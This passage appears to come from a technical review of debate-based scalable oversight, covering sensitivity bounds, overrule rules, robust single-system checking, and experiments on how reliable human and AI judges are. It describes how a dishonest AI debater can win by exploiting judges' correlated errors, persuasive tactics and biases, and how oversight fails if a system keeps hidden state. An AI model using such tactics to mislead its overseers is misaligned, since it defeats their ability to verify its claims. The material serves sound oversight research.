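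The fractional block sensitivity ρ measures this difference for any way of combining sub-claims. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If he uses the weights with the smallest sum and picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false. This ρ is equivalent to the stability parameter in prover-estimator debate.

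| Alice's argument | Fewest lies if her claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and she asserts 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| A majority is enough, and she asserts 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 must be true, and she asserts all 99 | 1 | 1% | 99 |

In a debate with d levels, each run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim and ends with one question to the human. With ρ = 4 and five levels, about 3,100 runs, and so 3,100 human answers, are enough to catch a false claim with 95 percent probability. Checking every lowest-level question would take 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) answers.

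Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so obfuscation no longer helps Alice. The guarantee also holds for every individual question and against any opponent, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues prove that the number of human answers needed can't be much lower. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 95 percent needs at least 0.9ρ^d human answers. The proof assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different and that the method learns about human judgment only by asking questions. For ordinary computations, well-known protocols do better by using the program's code, but we have no readable code for human judgment.

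### When the human misjudges a sub-claim

Stability protects against errors in Alice's sub-claims, which Bob and the human can correct. It also offers some protection against the human's own errors, but less than it may seem.

Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but the human reviewers would wrongly reject two of them. With a single level of debate, 11 runs catch a false claim 96 percent of the time. If Alice truthfully lists all 66 papers, each run has a 3 percent chance of selecting one of those two, so she loses at least once with probability 29 percent. If she lists only the other 64, she never loses, provided the rules allow a sensitivity of 64/15, or about 4.3. Training therefore teaches her to predict the reviewers' judgments. This is harmless here because the conclusion is still correct.

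The limit on sensitivity also constrains a dishonest Alice. With a limit of 4.3, she has to list at least 64 papers, but if her claim is false, at most 49 papers in total support it. She is safe only if the reviewers wrongly accept at least 15 papers, so the debate tolerates any 14 mistakes of this kind, even systematic ones.

But the mistakes may have a common cause. If the reviewers don't recognize a statistical error widespread in the field, they might wrongly accept 15 papers at once. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general gap in debate, which has no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

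More levels make the problem worse. A false sub-claim can pass if the reviewers misjudge 15 of the 99 parts below it, and each of those 15 can be misjudged in the same way. With five levels, errors on 15⁵ of the 99⁵ lowest-level questions, or 0.008 percent, can be enough for a false main claim to pass if they fall in the worst places.

### Letting one debater overrule the human

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute suggested a rule for debates in which the human makes systematic errors in unknown places. The rule assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human's answer to any question in that set. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement.

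In the papers example, suppose μ gives each of the 99 papers equal weight and ε is 10 percent, so Bob can reject nine papers. If 66 papers support Alice, she still has at least 57 and wins, but if only 50 support her, she loses as soon as Bob rejects one of them.

The difficulty is choosing μ. It could represent the questions people normally face or the questions that come up in debates between trained systems. The two can differ greatly, because a debater gains by steering towards questions that people get wrong. If people are wrong on 1 percent of ordinary questions, and the questions they get wrong are fifty times as common in debates, the error rate in debates is 50 percent. This is the coverage problem again, with a density ratio of 50.

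If μ represents debate questions and ε stays at 1 percent, Bob can correct only a small part of these errors. If μ represents ordinary questions, he can correct all the errors, but he can also do far more harm. The questions that matter to one debate may be a tiny fraction of all ordinary questions, so he could replace every answer Alice needs. A commenter on the proposal raised this objection using the example of an oracle that knows whether any program will eventually stop. Bob could overrule every answer it gives about one program, and Alice could then win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle.

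Irving's proposal also needs Bob to fix his set before the debate, although the set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking that copy, separately for each question, whether it would overrule the human. Sampling random questions from μ then tests whether the copy overrules too often. For this to work, Bob has to anticipate much of the debate.

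Developers could set ε in two ways. They could have teams of experts carefully answer a sample of questions to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong, or they could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method gives as much protection as the task allows, but doesn't show that that protection is enough.

### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate theorems also assume that one of the two debaters is honest and roughly as capable as the other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop this assumption for procedures that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. A single AI system lists the human answers it claims the procedure would receive and proves that the result follows from them. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must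 be false, so enough random checks will probably find one. With ε = 1 percent, about 300 checks do so with 95 percent probability.

Robustness also covers systematic human errors. Suppose a procedure tolerates changes to 2 percent of its answers, and the real human is wrong on 1 percent of the questions it asks. M(H) is still the right answer, but this leaves a tolerance of only 1 percent for lies, so the number of checks needed to catch them rises from about 150 to about 300. The human's error rate has to stay within 1 percent on the questions this procedure asks, not just on ordinary ones.

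Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. If each person is independently wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority of five is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if 60 percent of people share a misconception, a majority of five randomly chosen people is wrong 68 percent of the time. When every answer in a procedure matters, any single-system protocol must check all of them.

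The early protocols require a lot of work from the checker. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by saving the AI system's state and restoring it before each question, so that its answers can't depend on the other questions. In the paper's experiment, a typical run needed about 76 queries to check procedures with up to 67 million queries, although an image classifier replaced the human. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the restoration doesn't erase.

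All these theorems treat the human's answers as the standard. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead assume that a claim is true or false in itself and that a person may carry out a check badly. Suppose that a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

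q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, and the person rejects the claim if any check fails. If they accept the claim when the score reaches 20, they accept a false claim with probability at most 5 percent, whatever the AI system does.

In the papers' example, q is about 0.75. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.775 and the person needs 12 passed checks, one more than with perfect checking. The main effect is on true claims, whose guaranteed probability of acceptance is only 0.9¹², or 28 percent, because any of the 12 checks may go wrong. With c = 0.99, the guarantee rises to 90 percent.

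The value of c has to hold for every claim and after every possible conversation. If a persuasive system lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 without anyone noticing, a false claim can get through 12 passed checks 20 percent of the time. If the judge never notices a certain kind of error, c is zero for claims with that error and the guarantee disappears. A judge can miss such errors every time and still have high average accuracy.

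### Wrong verdicts as training data

In practice, the debaters also have to learn what convinces the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of questions for which the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, not the right answers. Realizability here means that the judge follows some rule from a class the debaters know. Let d be the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when every verdict follows the rule. If k verdicts are corrupted, every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes on some problems. Debaters who cooperate to learn the rule can keep the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

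In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, k corrupted answers cause only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. In debate, k corrupted verdicts cause about d times as many. With d = 10 and 1,000 corrupted verdicts, that is roughly 10,000 mistakes rather than 1,000, ignoring constants.

One example shows why verdicts are such weak evidence. All questions have the same unknown yes-or-no answer. Each question has four possible exchanges of arguments, one of which leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who choose at random get the right verdict 75 percent of the time, so they soon work out the answer and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions follow. But if a random third of the questions always get the wrong verdict, the right verdict appears only half the time (⅔ × 75 percent). The verdicts then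 give the debaters no information about the answer. Over 300 questions, about 100 of them with corrupted verdicts, the debaters make 150 mistakes on average.

### How reliable are people as judges?

Experiments usually have people judge whole debates rather than the simple questions at the end of a recursive debate, so the measured error rates can't be used directly in the theorems. The experiments do show what kinds of errors to expect.

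In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific topics. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy didn't improve when a single system argued for an assigned answer.

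How an accuracy of 57.6 percent affects training depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If each person were independently right with that probability on every question, a majority of 101 people would be right about 94 percent of the time. If everyone were right about the same 57.6 percent of questions and wrong about the rest, adding judges wouldn't help, and training would teach the wrong answer to 42.4 percent of the questions. In a separate test with groups of human judges, weighting votes by confidence or a similar measure raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, which still left more than a third of the answers wrong.

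AI judges are cheaper, but their results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, judges in a correct minority changed their minds more often than judges in a mistaken minority.

Style also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case to win the judge over. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single tactic had a statistically significant effect. The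 experiment used only debates in which the tactic had already influenced at least one AI judge, so typical attempts may have less effect.

The tactics helped true and false accusations alike, so they might partly cancel out if both debaters used them. But if training limits the honest debater to sound arguments, only the dishonest one benefits from the tactics. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but a shift of 8.6 points would more than erase the 7.6-point lead over chance that Carro and colleagues found.

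Giving judges time to investigate may not prevent their errors. In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment used simple protocols, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the results provide little evidence about more elaborate forms of oversight.

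Error rates measured before training probably understate how often human judges err. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers can measure errors on the right distribution by recording the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. If careful experts check 300 of the judge's answers to these questions and find no mistakes, the error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Developers would have to repeat the check as training continues and the questions change, and it would miss any mistake that the experts also make.
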